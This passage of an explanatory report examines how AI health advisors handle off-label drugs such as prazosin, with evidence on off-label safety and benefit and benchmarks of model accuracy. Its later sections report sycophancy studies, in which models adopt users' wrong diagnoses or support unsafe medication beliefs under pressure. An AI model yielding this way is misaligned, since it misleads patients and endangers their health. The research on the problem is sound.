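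The label-only answer is accurate, but it gives this patient little protection because the patient already knows the drug's name and can look it up elsewhere, probably with less careful warnings. The answer is also incomplete. According to *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder*, sertraline and paroxetine are the only drugs with FDA approval for PTSD, but the 2023 guideline recommends a third antidepressant, venlafaxine, just as strongly. Lappas and colleagues also found little sign that antidepressants of the same type as sertraline and paroxetine help with sleep problems in PTSD, which the patient asked about.

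The other two answers give nearly the same facts but differ in whether the advisor proposes the drug, and a reader may not notice the difference. An advisor that mentions prazosin without recommending it therefore has to state its judgment explicitly, for example by saying "it usually isn't the first treatment to try". Goodfellow Unit's *Prazosin for PTSD nightmares*, a short note for general practitioners, similarly calls the drug a reasonable option for some patients, particularly when other treatments haven't worked.

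If a psychiatrist asked the same question, the four-factor answer would add dosing details. In the trials that CFPCLearn reviewed, patients started on 1 mg at bedtime and increased the dose every few days or every week, to an average of roughly 5 to 15 mg a day.

### What a good disclosure contains

Wilkes and Johns's list for doctors covers approval, alternatives and research. An AI advisor should also explain why the use is off-label, what could go wrong and what to ask the prescriber. For prazosin, a full disclosure would cover these points:

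- **Status:** The FDA has approved prazosin for high blood pressure, but not for nightmares or PTSD.
- **Reason:** Prazosin is an old generic drug, so no company has much to gain from applying, and the failure of the largest trial would make an application harder. The advisor should present this as a likely explanation, not a known fact.
- **Evidence:** Several small trials found fewer or milder nightmares, the largest found no benefit, and the 2023 US guideline weakly recommends the drug for this purpose.
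- **Approved alternative:** Sertraline and paroxetine are approved for PTSD, though not specifically for nightmares. The guideline's authors prefer certain trauma-focused therapies to any drug, as *The Management of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder and Acute Stress Disorder* (2024) explains.
- **Risks:** About 46% of patients on prazosin reported dizziness, compared with 39% on placebo, and 16% had a dry mouth, compared with 4%. Blood pressure can drop when the person stands up, which is why doctors raise the dose slowly.
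- **Questions for the prescriber:** Is my blood pressure high enough for this to be safe? Does it interact with anything I take? How long should we try it before deciding that it hasn't worked?

Few people would read all of this in a first reply. The advisor can give the option's approval status, the state of the evidence and the main risk in two sentences, then offer the rest.

Patients seem to get less information about approval from current models than doctors do. The term "off-label" appeared in 16.9% of the audit's answers to clinicians but only 7.9% of its answers to patients, who are less likely to know a drug's status already. Part of the gap must exist because the answers to patients mentioned fewer off-label drugs. Searching for the term would also have missed plainer phrases such as "not officially approved for this", which a model might reasonably use with a patient.

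### Working out who is asking

The weakest part of the four-factor policy is its reliance on the user's role, which an ordinary chatbot can't check. Anyone can type "I'm a psychiatrist". If saying so gets a fuller answer, the policy rewards lying. Someone who lies may also miss the referral that models nearly always give patients.

Falsely claiming to be a medical professional doesn't achieve much when the drug requires a prescription. A patient who poses as a psychiatrist may learn the usual dose of prazosin, but still has to persuade a real doctor to prescribe it. The lie is more dangerous when the person already has the tablets or can buy the product without a prescription. In those cases an advisor shouldn't relax its warnings merely because the user claims to be a professional.

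Guessing a user's role from their writing is worse than accepting the role they state. Each role in the audit had one fixed writing style, so the results can't separate the effect of role on the answers from the effect of style. Flathers and colleagues cite earlier research in which tone, syntax and demographic markers changed the treatments that models recommended. If an advisor guessed roles from writing, a nurse typing quickly in a second language might get the simplified answer, and a well-read patient the full one. People with less education would tend to hear about fewer options, and many of them also have less access to specialists who could tell them about the rest.

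Researchers could measure this by giving a model a patient's question with and without spelling mistakes, or a doctor's question in chart style and in plain English. If the list of drugs changed, the model would be responding to style. Flathers and colleagues propose extending their audit in a related way, by varying demographic and socioeconomic details while keeping the role the same.

Developers can avoid most of the guessing about users' roles by building separate products for professionals. A company could check a doctor's licence at sign-up, or a hospital could give staff access through its own systems. The professional product could discuss doses and second-line drugs freely, while the public chatbot gave everyone the same cautious information. This wouldn't help a doctor who uses the public chatbot out of habit, and a verified doctor may still be asking about their own nightmares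 rather than a patient's. But the public chatbot's mistakes about users' roles would matter less.

When the user's role does matter, the advisor can also ask a quick question, such as "Are you asking for yourself or for someone you treat?" People can still lie, but asking avoids giving someone less information because the advisor guessed their role from their spelling.

### Telling clinicians more than patients

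An advisor would need a reason to tell a psychiatrist about prazosin but not the person who has the nightmares, even if it could identify every user correctly. The patient bears the risks of taking the treatment and of going without it, and has to consent to whatever the doctor proposes.

The prescription requirement weakens the usual defence of silence, which is that patients may misjudge the evidence or act on it without an examination. That risk is a good reason to explain the evidence carefully, but a patient who asks a doctor about prazosin gets an examination before getting the drug. The doctor may have to spend part of the appointment explaining why it's unsuitable, but this is a small drawback compared with years of untreated nightmares.

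Some doctors won't know about the drug, which weakens any reply from defenders that a referral is enough. Readers' comments under CFPCLearn's summary ranged from "Improves nightmares" to "not very effective", and one reader wrote "never heard about it". If a chatbot sent a patient to that reader without naming the drug, the patient might not learn that it exists.

The case for withholding doses is stronger. Someone who already has prazosin at home for high blood pressure could copy the average dose from the trials, skip the gradual increase and faint. The advisor can guard against this by explaining that doctors start with a low dose and raise it slowly, and that patients shouldn't change their dose on their own. But if a patient has a prescription for 1 mg at bedtime and asks whether that is a normal starting dose, the advisor should simply confirm that it is.

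## How well approval predicts benefit and harm

How firmly an AI advisor should speak about prazosin or metformin depends partly on how much a missing approval counts against a drug. Most off-label prescribing has little good evidence behind it, which favours caution. But in two large studies that sorted off-label uses by strength of evidence, patients taking drugs for well-supported off-label uses did about as well as those on approved treatments.

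### How much off-label prescribing has good support

Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, used a 2001 survey in which American doctors reported what they prescribed and why. For 160 common drugs, 21% of use was off-label, and 73% of that had little or no scientific support, the figure Mithani cites. Dartmouth Medical School's *Doctors Widely Prescribe Drugs For Uses Not Approved by the FDA* (2006) explains that a use counted as supported only if a leading compendium listed it as having at least good evidence. The unsupported group therefore includes both uses that had failed in trials and uses nobody had tested. Dartmouth Medicine notes that the study did not assess patient safety.

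Newer estimates depend on how researchers define off-label use. Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, matched 1.6 million American prescriptions from 2016 to 2021 with the medical conditions that households reported. About 44% were off-label when they considered only the condition linked to each prescription, compared with 25% when they accepted any condition the patient had. The 44% figure can be wrong because households may name the wrong condition, and the 25% figure leaves out off-label prescriptions for patients who also have a condition the drug is approved for.

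The same data suggest that a drug's list of approved uses is a poor safety check. About 56% of prescriptions for approved uses went to patients with a condition that the researchers' database lists as a contraindication, compared with 49% of off-label prescriptions. Both rates are probably high because the database defines contraindications very broadly. A British study that Blankart and Lichtenberg cite found contraindicated use in only about four in 1,000 patients taking several drugs.

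Doctors rely on off-label drugs more when they treat children. Rutgers' *Office-based doctors are ordering medications off-label for children at increasing rates* describes a study of children's visits to US doctors' offices from 2006 to 2015. Among visits where doctors ordered any drug, the share with an off-label order rose from 42% to 47%. The most common off-label orders were for antihistamines and several classes of antibiotics for respiratory infections. Many of these infections are viral and don't respond to antibiotics.

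Off-label treatment is the norm in child psychiatry. In *Off-label drug use in children and adolescents treated with antidepressants and antipsychotics*, Taurines, Gerlach and colleagues (2025) followed 700 patients at 18 centres in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. They classed 67% of the courses of treatment as off-label, including 82% of those with antipsychotics. About half of the off-label antidepressant courses were off-label only because of the patient's age. Using a drug outside its approved age range usually requires less extrapolation than using it for an untested condition, though children can respond differently from adults.

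When adults are prescribed antidepressants off-label, the supporting evidence is often for a related drug. *Off-label indications for antidepressants in primary care* (Wong, Motulsky and colleagues, 2017) studied prescriptions by 174 doctors in Canada. Pulse reports that about a third were off-label and that strong evidence supported only 16% of those. For about 40%, strong evidence supported another drug in the same class, as when citalopram was prescribed for panic disorder and the evidence was for sertraline. The remaining 45% had no strong evidence for the drug or any other in its class, and the most common of these was trazodone for insomnia. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025) estimates that Americans filled about 24 million trazodone prescriptions in 2019, at least 85% of them off-label.

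Cancer doctors depart from drug labels much more often than from guidelines. *Systematic analysis of off-label and off-guideline cancer therapy usage* (2024) covers 165,912 US patients, of whom 18.6% received at least one off-label drug treatment and 4.4% at least one that guidelines did not recommend. So at least three-quarters of the patients treated off-label received only treatments that guidelines recommended.

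However, guidelines sometimes support off-label uses that lack strong trials. In *Mapping the therapeutic versatility of WHO essential medicines*, Kateel, Hegde and Holla (2025) searched a compendium for off-label uses of 486 drugs on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines. Guidelines included 64% of the uses they found, but only 11% of the uses had the compendium's highest grade of evidence. The compendium's editors had already judged these uses worth listing, so off-label uses in general probably have weaker support. An AI advisor that recommended every use in a guideline would need to say how good the evidence was.

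The share of poorly supported off-label prescriptions can also change quickly. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* reports that 30% of off-label prescribing for inpatients in one obstetrics department lacked sufficient evidence in early 2021. A year later, after the new law on doctors took effect, the figure was 9%. Data from one department can't show that the law caused the change, but they suggest that the share isn't fixed at Radley's 73%.

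### Side effects in Quebec

*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale et al., 2016) tested whether the strength of evidence for a drug's use affects patients' safety. The study used electronic records from primary care clinics in Quebec, where doctors had to enter their reasons for each new prescription and for stopping a drug. The records covered 151,305 new prescriptions for 46,021 adults from 2005 to 2009. According to MDedge's *Off-label prescriptions frequently cause adverse events*, 11.8% of the prescriptions were off-label, and four-fifths of those lacked strong evidence.

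The researchers counted 3,484 cases in which a patient stopped a drug because of an adverse event. They then compared the rates for approved and off-label uses, adjusting for differences such as sex and the number of other drugs taken.

| Type of use | Adverse events per 10,000 person-months | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 12.5 | 1 (comparison group) |
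| All off-label | 19.7 | 1.44 (1.30–1.60) |
| Off-label with strong evidence | 13.2 | 1.10 (0.88–1.38) |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37–1.72) |

A hazard ratio of 1.54 means the event rate was 54% higher than in the comparison group. At these rates, 1,000 people each taking a drug for a year would have about 15 adverse events if the use was approved, 16 if it was off-label with strong evidence, and 26 if it was off-label without strong evidence.

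The result counts against a label-only rule, because almost all the extra risk was in the poorly supported group. But it doesn't prove that well-supported off-label uses are as safe as approved ones, since the confidence interval runs from 12% fewer adverse events to 38% more. Doctors may also have given poorly supported drugs to sicker patients for whom other treatments had failed, and statistical adjustment can't fully correct for such differences.

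It is also unclear why better evidence should reduce side effects. Olanzapine causes weight gain whether a patient takes it for schizophrenia or, off-label, for depression. Researchers may have worked out suitable doses for the well-tested uses, or patients may put up with side effects when a drug is helping them. The study counted drugs that patients stopped, so a useless drug could look more harmful than an effective one with the same side effects.

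Some facts about the patient predicted adverse events better than approval did. People taking five to seven drugs had adverse events at more than three times the rate of people taking one or two. An AI advisor trying to prevent side effects would therefore learn more from asking what other drugs someone takes than from checking whether the use is approved.

The evidence is less clear for children. *Off-label prescribing for allergic diseases in children* cites a review that found too little good evidence to tell whether off-label use makes adverse reactions more likely.

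### Survival in Australian cancer patients

Eguale and colleagues measured harm but not benefit. Lin, Thavaneswaran and colleagues (2026) examined benefit in *Genomic Therapy Matching in Rare and Refractory Cancers*. They analysed tumours from 3,383 Australians with advanced cancer who had exhausted or could not tolerate standard treatment, looking for genetic changes that a drug might target. They then followed the 1,318 patients who received further drug treatment.

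The grade for each match between a drug and a genetic change depended on the evidence for it in the type of cancer being treated. The top grades covered approved uses and unapproved uses with good results in clinical trials. A lower grade covered drugs that had worked against the same genetic change in a different cancer, and the lowest covered matches based on laboratory or early clinical evidence.

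Among patients whose tumours had a genetic change that could be matched to a top-grade drug, those who received such a drug survived for a median of 21.2 months, compared with 12.8 months for those who had other treatment. After adjustment, Lin and colleagues estimated a 40% lower risk of death (confidence interval 18% to 56%). Managed Healthcare Executive's *Australian study finds genomic therapy matching improves survival* (2026) reports that the benefit was similar for drugs that regulators had approved and drugs that had only strong data from phase 2 trials, the middle stage of testing.

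Drugs approved for a different cancer did much worse. Patients who received one based only on the genetic change survived for a median of 13.6 months, compared with 12.5 months for patients on unmatched treatment. After adjustment, Lin and colleagues found that the first group's risk of death was 40% higher than the second's, though the interval ran from no difference to 96% higher. The prescriptions were plausible because the drug had already worked against the same target in another cancer. A language model could easily produce the same reasoning, and a patient who had run out of options could understandably find it persuasive.

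Only 116 patients received a top-grade matched drug, and treatment was not randomized, so patients who were fitter or had better access to care may have been more likely to receive one. Still, both studies found that the important divide was between uses with stronger and weaker evidence, and neither found much difference between approved uses and well-supported unapproved ones.

### Off-label uses that failed

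Heart drugs provide the best-known warning against trusting a plausible off-label use. Patients who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are at higher risk of sudden death. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress these beats, expecting to save lives. *Flecainide How and When* reports that the FDA had first approved one of these drugs, flecainide, for sustained ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm.

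In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, described in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, researchers assigned 755 heart attack survivors with frequent extra beats to flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and 743 to a placebo. They stopped the trial after following patients for an average of ten months because those on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5).

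An earlier trial had pointed to the danger. In 1980, nine of 49 patients with suspected heart attacks died after taking lorcainide, a related drug, compared with one in the placebo group. *Reporting bias in medical research* explains that the investigators attributed the difference to chance, and did not publish the trial until 1993 because the company had dropped the drug for commercial reasons. An AI advisor trained on everything published by 1985 would have missed this trial too.

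The large trial justified a strong warning for heart attack survivors whose hearts pump weakly. But *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors overgeneralized from it and avoided the drug in many other heart conditions, such as thickened heart muscle, on which the trial had no direct evidence. An advisor can make the same mistake by rejecting a drug for every use because one off-label use failed.

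The FDA had approved gabapentin for epilepsy, but Dartmouth Medical School reports that 83% of its prescriptions in 2001 were off-label and that two-thirds of those had little or no support. Doctors commonly prescribed it for bipolar disorder, but in a trial that Pande and colleagues published in 2000, patients who added gabapentin to their usual medicine improved less than those who added a placebo. Warner-Lambert, whose Parke-Davis division sold the drug, pleaded guilty in 2004 to promoting unapproved uses. Using prescription counts to judge gabapentin in a model would therefore have partly measured the company's marketing.

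### Off-label uses that trials supported

Unlike flecainide, beta-blockers did better in trials than doctors expected. These drugs slow the heart, and doctors long avoided them in heart failure because they seemed likely to weaken the heart further. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* attributes their widespread use for the condition to unexpected trial results. In one such trial, CIBIS-II (1999), 11.8% of patients on bisoprolol died, compared with 17.3% on placebo. European regulators have approved bisoprolol for heart failure. The US label has covered only high blood pressure, but American guidelines recommend the drug for heart failure.

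Anti-vomiting drugs are a more everyday example of successful off-label use. The FDA approved ondansetron to prevent vomiting caused by chemotherapy and surgery, but doctors also give it to children with stomach viruses. In a 2006 trial by Freedman and colleagues, 14% of children given ondansetron in an emergency department vomited while drinking fluids afterwards, compared with 35% of those given a placebo. Daniel Horton, senior author on the study that Rutgers describes, cites this kind of use as an example of off-label prescribing with high-quality evidence.

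Randomised trials supported both uses, as they did aspirin when doctors were prescribing it to prevent heart attacks without FDA approval. An advisor would have had good reasons to recommend these treatments at the time. By contrast, someone who recommended flecainide after a heart attack in 1985 was relying on the drug's effect on heart rhythm and hoping it would improve survival.

### Why famous cases are a poor guide

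Either side could go on adding cases, because people remember treatments for how they turned out. A failure becomes famous when someone runs a large trial of a popular treatment, but most off-label uses never get one. Once a company gets a proven use onto the label, that use is no longer off-label, so a survey of today's off-label uses leaves out some of the best ones from the past. Unpublished failures, such as the lorcainide trial, have the opposite effect and make off-label uses look better than they are.

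Some approved uses are later withdrawn. The FDA sometimes grants accelerated approval to a drug on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, and asks the company to confirm the benefit later. Among cancer uses approved this way from 1995 to 2024, ConcertAI, a health data company, counts 107 whose benefit later trials verified, 31 that were withdrawn and 66 still under study. Of the uses with a settled outcome, 22% were withdrawn. Some withdrawn uses stayed in clinical guidelines, so checking a guideline wouldn't always have revealed the withdrawal.

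A fair comparison would start with every off-label use that doctors had adopted by a certain date and record how each performed in later trials. The Quebec and Australian studies come closer to this than any list of famous drugs, because the researchers chose the patients before they knew the results.

### How much weight a small trial deserves

Suppose an approved drug helps 40% of patients. An off-label drug helped 60% in one small trial, but similar treatments help only 30% on average. Results from small trials are often too high, so the advisor should expect the off-label drug's true success rate to be between 30% and 60%. It should compare that estimate, rather than the trial's 60%, with the approved drug's 40%.

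Let *w* be the weight that the trial deserves, from 0 for a worthless trial to 1 for a perfect one. The estimated success rate is then

0.30 × (1 − *w*) + 0.60 × *w* = 0.30 + 0.30*w*

The off-label drug is better than the approved one if the estimate exceeds 0.40, which requires *w* to be greater than one third. If the off-label drug also has extra side effects as bad as losing 5 percentage points of benefit, the estimate must exceed 0.45, which requires *w* to be greater than one half.

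The weight depends partly on the size of the trial. A standard method compares how much true success rates vary among similar treatments with how much the trial's result could vary by chance. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, their variance is 0.01. The chance variance of a 60% success rate among *n* patients is 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ *n*, or 0.24 ÷ *n*. The weight is

*w* = 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.24 ÷ *n*)

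| Patients who took the off-label drug | Weight | Estimated success rate | After subtracting extra harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 39% | 34% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 44% | 39% |
| 100 | 0.81 | 54% | 49% |

In this example with invented figures, the approved drug is the better choice with ten patients, the answer depends on the side effects with 20, and the off-label drug is clearly better with 100. The same reported result can therefore justify opposite advice, depending on the number of patients.

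Enrolling more patients can't make up for a badly designed trial. Suppose the researchers picked promising patients or had no control group, which could shift the result by about 10 points in either direction. That adds another 0.01 to the bottom of the fraction, so *w* stays below one half however many patients the trial enrols, and the off-label drug's estimated benefit never outweighs its extra harms.

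The choice of similar treatments also matters. If these treatments helped only 10% of patients on average, *w* would have to exceed 0.6 even without extra side effects. Given the Australian results, an advisor would have good reason to start from a low figure for a cancer drug approved for another type of tumour. The advisor would also have good reason to start from a higher figure for an antidepressant if closely related drugs work for the same condition.

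A label-only rule in effect sets *w* to zero for every off-label use, however good the trials, while an advisor that repeats published success rates uncritically sets it to one. The second mistake is a particular risk for an AI system that can search thousands of papers, because the most impressive result it finds is likely to be partly due to luck.

### Whose approval counts

The calculation assumes that the approved drug's 40% is reliable, but regulators can disagree about the same drug. *Prescribing behavior of antidepressants for depressive disorders* lists escitalopram as one of two antidepressants with FDA approval for depression in children and adolescents. In the table of German approvals that Taurines and colleagues used, escitalopram has no approved use for anyone under 18. Prescribing it to a depressed 15-year-old could therefore be on-label in the United States but off-label in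 Germany.

Statistics on off-label use depend on which country's labels researchers use. Taurines and colleagues applied German labels to their Swiss and Austrian patients too. McGill University's *BEWARE* explains that the Quebec study counted a use as off-label if Health Canada had not approved it. Some of those prescriptions might therefore have been on-label in the United States.

Regulators also reach the same decision at different times. The FDA approved fluoxetine for depression in children in 2003, and German approval followed in 2006. Taurines and colleagues cite a study in which the off-label share of antidepressant prescriptions for German minors fell from 58% in 2004 to 41% in 2011, and attribute this partly to the new approval. Some of the decline came from doctors prescribing more fluoxetine, but the approval would have lowered the figure even if prescribing had not changed.

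Some US approvals have also rested on disputed evidence. In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it cleared a protein linked to the disease from the brain. None of the agency's 11 outside advisers had accepted the company's one favourable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. The FDA assumed that improving a measurement would help patients, the same kind of assumption that had failed with flecainide. European regulators refused the drug that December, and its maker abandoned it in 2024.

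Political pressure can affect the process too. In March 2020, after President Trump promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19, the FDA authorised its emergency use in some hospital patients. Critics said the agency had given in to the White House. The FDA withdrew the authorisation in June. In the British RECOVERY trial, 27% of hospital patients on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25% on usual care. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it gave no sign of benefit. Emergency authorisation requires less evidence than approval, though a patient might not notice the difference if a chatbot said the FDA had "authorised" a treatment.

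The FDA does not always yield to pressure. Trump also promoted leucovorin for autism, but in 2026 the FDA approved the drug only for the rare folate disorder. Cases like aducanumab are a reason to check the evidence behind an approval, but the FDA's judgment still has value. Its reviewers see trial data that outsiders often can't, and most of its decisions don't cause disputes like these.

An advisor can compare one regulator's decision with those of others. AI systems currently seem to do this rarely for users, since the models that Flathers and colleagues audited hardly ever mentioned a regulator other than the FDA. In early 2022, an advisor that mentioned only the FDA could have told someone with early Alzheimer's that aducanumab was approved, without mentioning that European regulators had just refused to approve it.

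## How well AI systems judge options outside approval

Someone who learned that American and European regulators disagreed about aducanumab would want to know which was right. An AI advisor can help only if its judgment is good. Judging options outside approval takes four separate abilities: knowing what the label contains, weighing the evidence for uses it omits, recognising the person's condition, and keeping to a sound answer when the person wants a different one.

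Recent tests suggest that models recall labels poorly but answer much better when given the right passage. Models also tend to apply guidelines too rigidly to complicated patients, and many give in when users insist. None of these tests covered the strongest models available in December 2026, which probably make fewer such mistakes.

### Knowing the label

In *Addressing Overprescribing Challenges*, Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave older models pairs of drugs and diseases from PrimeKG, a public database of medical facts. For each pair, the model had to choose between "indication" (an approved use), "contraindication" and "off-label use". GPT-4 labelled 72% of the off-label uses as indications and only 20% as off-label. With "unknown" as a fourth choice, it labelled 2% of the off-label uses correctly.

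Wording may explain part of this, since doctors often use "indication" loosely for any accepted reason to prescribe a drug. GPT-4's errors about contraindications were more worrying. It called 31% of them off-label uses, which makes a use the label warns against sound like one the label merely omits. Meta's Llama 3 did far worse, classing 91% of contraindications as approved uses, though both models are long out of date.

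Contraindications may be harder for models because people write about them less. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, compared Wikipedia's articles on 574 drugs with the facts in PrimeKG. The articles named 20% of the approved uses checked, but only 10% of the contraindications. Abstracts of medical papers had a similar gap, even though half of the searches were for papers on harms.

The researchers then gave multiple-choice questions to five versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. The largest version answered 50% of questions about approved uses correctly, 36% about off-label uses and 27% about contraindications, where guessing would score 20%. It beat the smallest version by 18 points on approved uses but by only 5 on contraindications. All five are tiny by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence about ChatGPT or Claude. But larger models are trained on much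 of the same text, and may also answer questions about what a drug is for more accurately than questions about who should avoid it.

FDA labels don't have this gap, as they named 24% of the approved uses and 23% of the contraindications in PrimeKG. Both figures are low partly because PrimeKG often lists a narrower condition than the label does. However, the "Contraindications" section of the labels contained fewer than 3% of PrimeKG's contraindications. Most of the others that the labels named were in warnings, precautions and advice for particular groups of patients, so an advisor that reads only the "Contraindications" section will miss most of them.

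Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *FDARxBench*, tested larger models on the labels themselves. With help from FDA staff who assess generic drugs, they produced 17,223 questions from 700 labels, on details such as how food affects a drug's absorption. The models answered from memory, with the whole label, or with only the passage containing the answer. The table gives their accuracy on questions answerable from a single section of the label.

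| Model | From memory | With the whole label | With the right passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 37% | 56% | 79% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 55% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 54% | 82% |

Models probably recall a drug's main uses better than details like these. An AI system wrote the questions, and human checks suggest that some are flawed, so even a perfect model might not score 100%. Still, giving the models the right passage more than doubled every model's accuracy. Giving them the whole label helped much less because they had trouble finding the answer in a long document.

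The benchmark also included 3,935 questions that could not be answered from the label. The strongest models declined to answer nearly all of them, but they also declined some that could be answered from the label. For an off-label use, an advisor has to notice that the label doesn't cover the use, then search guidelines, compendia and trials. This benchmark doesn't measure how well models do that search.

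### Weighing the evidence

Off-label uses have no agreed answer key, so the closest recent test of this ability concerns the safety of prescriptions in general. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, on the records of patients in north-west England. The model had to find problems with each patient's medicines and propose what to do about them. It could not consult drug references, and the records did not include doctors' written notes. An experienced clinician graded its output for 277 patients, some of whom the researchers had chosen because their prescriptions looked risky.

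The model flagged all 206 patients whom the clinician judged to have a problem, along with 12 of the 71 judged to have none. But it identified every problem correctly in only 121 of the 206, and proposed the right response for 71 of those 121. Its output was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients (47%), counting the 59 it rightly did not flag.

The researchers sorted 178 failures by cause:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
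|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when information was missing | 51 | Withholding methotrexate because of an interaction, without asking the specialist whether a serious illness might return |
| Applying guidelines without regard to the patient | 49 | Restarting every heart drug that a frail 80-year-old woman had stopped nine months earlier |
| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Treating two strengths of ramipril as a mistake, when the patient needed both to make up the dose |
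| Wrong facts | 25 | Mistaking a brand of angina drug for an opioid |
| Right goal, unsafe steps | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it gradually |

Only 14% of the failures came from wrong facts, so a better drug database would have prevented few of them. Some of the rest may have happened because of the missing notes, which might have explained why the 80-year-old had stopped her medicines. The 47% could also be too generous, because the clinician saw the model's output before judging each case. The researchers judged that about 92% of the failures would have caused at most mild harm if someone had acted on them.

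The model was also inconsistent. When the researchers reran it on patients it had first judged to have no problem, it flagged a problem more than a third of the time.

The same weaknesses would affect advice about metformin. An advisor working from the guideline might suggest it to anyone with prediabetes and a high body mass index, including a frail 80-year-old who would gain little from avoiding diabetes in ten years' time. It might also suggest metformin without asking about kidney disease, just as the NHS system suggested drugs without the information it needed.

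Older models did much worse on treatment decisions. *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (2025) tested four models from autumn 2023 on seven intensive care patients, and seven pharmacists each reviewed the drug regimens the models proposed. The pharmacists found a life-threatening recommendation in 16% of their reviews of GPT-4's regimens and 57% of their reviews of Claude 2's. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4 about one candidate drug at a time, and it selected an average of 86 drugs per hospital patient, compared with the 23 that doctors had prescribed. These results don't describe the advisors people use now.

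Researchers could test off-label judgment more directly by giving a model only the evidence available on a certain date and comparing its verdict with later trials. Those trials would have to finish after the model's training. Flecainide after a heart attack, for example, would not be a fair test for current models, because their training data already includes the result of the decisive trial.

### Recognising the condition

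A drug with excellent evidence for treating one illness can still be wrong for the person asking if they have a different one. Flathers and colleagues therefore think that how much an advisor should tell someone depends on how well the evidence supports the option for a condition and on whether the model could distinguish that condition from similar ones using only what the person typed.

Their example is lisdexamfetamine, which suits binge-eating disorder but can harm people with bulimia, who also feel unable to stop eating. People with bulimia try to undo the eating, for instance by vomiting, fasting or exercising hard, and may be too ashamed to mention it. Lisdexamfetamine is a stimulant, so it reduces appetite and strains the heart, which can be dangerous for someone who is already fasting or whose vomiting has upset the balance of salts in the blood.

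As an invented example, suppose 100 people describe binge eating to an advisor, of whom 70 have binge-eating disorder and 30 have bulimia. The advisor recognises 63 of the 70 but wrongly identifies 15 of the 30 as having the same disorder. It therefore suggests the stimulant to 78 people, 15 of whom (19%) have the wrong condition for it. Now suppose that first asking whether they ever vomit, fast or exercise hard after eating cuts these mistakes from 15 to three. The advisor then suggests the drug to 66 people, three of whom (5%) have the wrong condition. The evidence for the drug is the same in both cases, but the question prevents most of the mistaken suggestions.

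A label-only rule would not prevent this mistake, because lisdexamfetamine is approved for binge-eating disorder. An advisor can follow the label and still harm someone by matching them to the wrong approved condition. Misdiagnosis is less of a concern with metformin, since a blood test can detect prediabetes and the person usually already has the diagnosis. It is more of a concern with prazosin if someone describes nightmares but has never been assessed for PTSD.

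How well models recognise conditions depends heavily on the cases. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) cites results for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. It correctly answered 93% of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, but named the right diagnosis in only 51% of a set of longer, harder case reports. Published case reports probably contain more unusual illnesses than those people usually ask chatbots about, but they also include examination findings and test results that a person typing at home may not have.

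### Resisting a user who wants a particular answer

Even a model that recognises a condition may change its answer when the user disagrees. AI researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy. Manoranjan and colleagues tested it by giving nine models 1,391 cases written in the patient's voice. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses. Another AI model, playing the patient, then insisted on a particular diagnosis for three turns without reporting new symptoms.

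When the patient insisted on a wrong but plausible diagnosis, the models adopted it as their leading diagnosis in 32% of conversations on average. The two commercial models, which powered the free versions of Claude and ChatGPT, did better, at 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. When the patient insisted on a disease the researchers had made up, Google's open model Gemma 3 accepted it in half of conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

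GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes changed its original diagnosis even when it rejected the patient's idea. In conversations where the patient suggested a plausible but wrong diagnosis, it changed its leading diagnosis 41.5% of the time, usually to one that neither it nor the patient had put first. Some of those changes may have been improvements, because the cases were hard and the first answer was often wrong, but the patient had given it no reason to change.

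The most persuasive simulated patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had dismissed for years, and the models accepted this patient's belief in 43% of conversations. Real people with rare diseases do wait years for a diagnosis, so an advisor shouldn't treat such a history as a trick. It could suggest a test or a specialist on the basis of that history without agreeing that the person has the disease.

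Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, also tested whether models yield to user pressure about treatment. They wrote 600 five-turn conversations, including 200 in which the user wants a medicine or a risky change of treatment. One group of cases involved taking two products that both contain paracetamol. The user first asks a question based on an unsafe belief, then appeals to personal experience, friends and online articles, and finally demands agreement. Across 20 models, the share of answers that supported the unsafe belief rose from 5.9% at the first turn to 75.7% at the last.

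OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini did best, supporting the unsafe belief in 21.9% of its answers over all five turns. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also from 2026, did so in 66.1%. Telling the models not to give in to the user lowered the average from about 58% to 44%. The models did better on the medication cases than on those in which users played down worrying symptoms.

These rates depend heavily on the test. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports that five models gave sycophantic answers in only 7% of responses in longer medical conversations and 2.5% in single exchanges. The model from the NHS evaluation, gpt-oss-120b, supported the unsafe belief in 35% of its answers in MedPRESS but was sycophantic less than 1% of the time in this study. Joy and Farhan's users push unusually hard, and an answer that supports the user's belief counts as unsafe even if it includes sensible warnings. Their figures therefore reflect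 what determined users can obtain more than what happens in an ordinary conversation.

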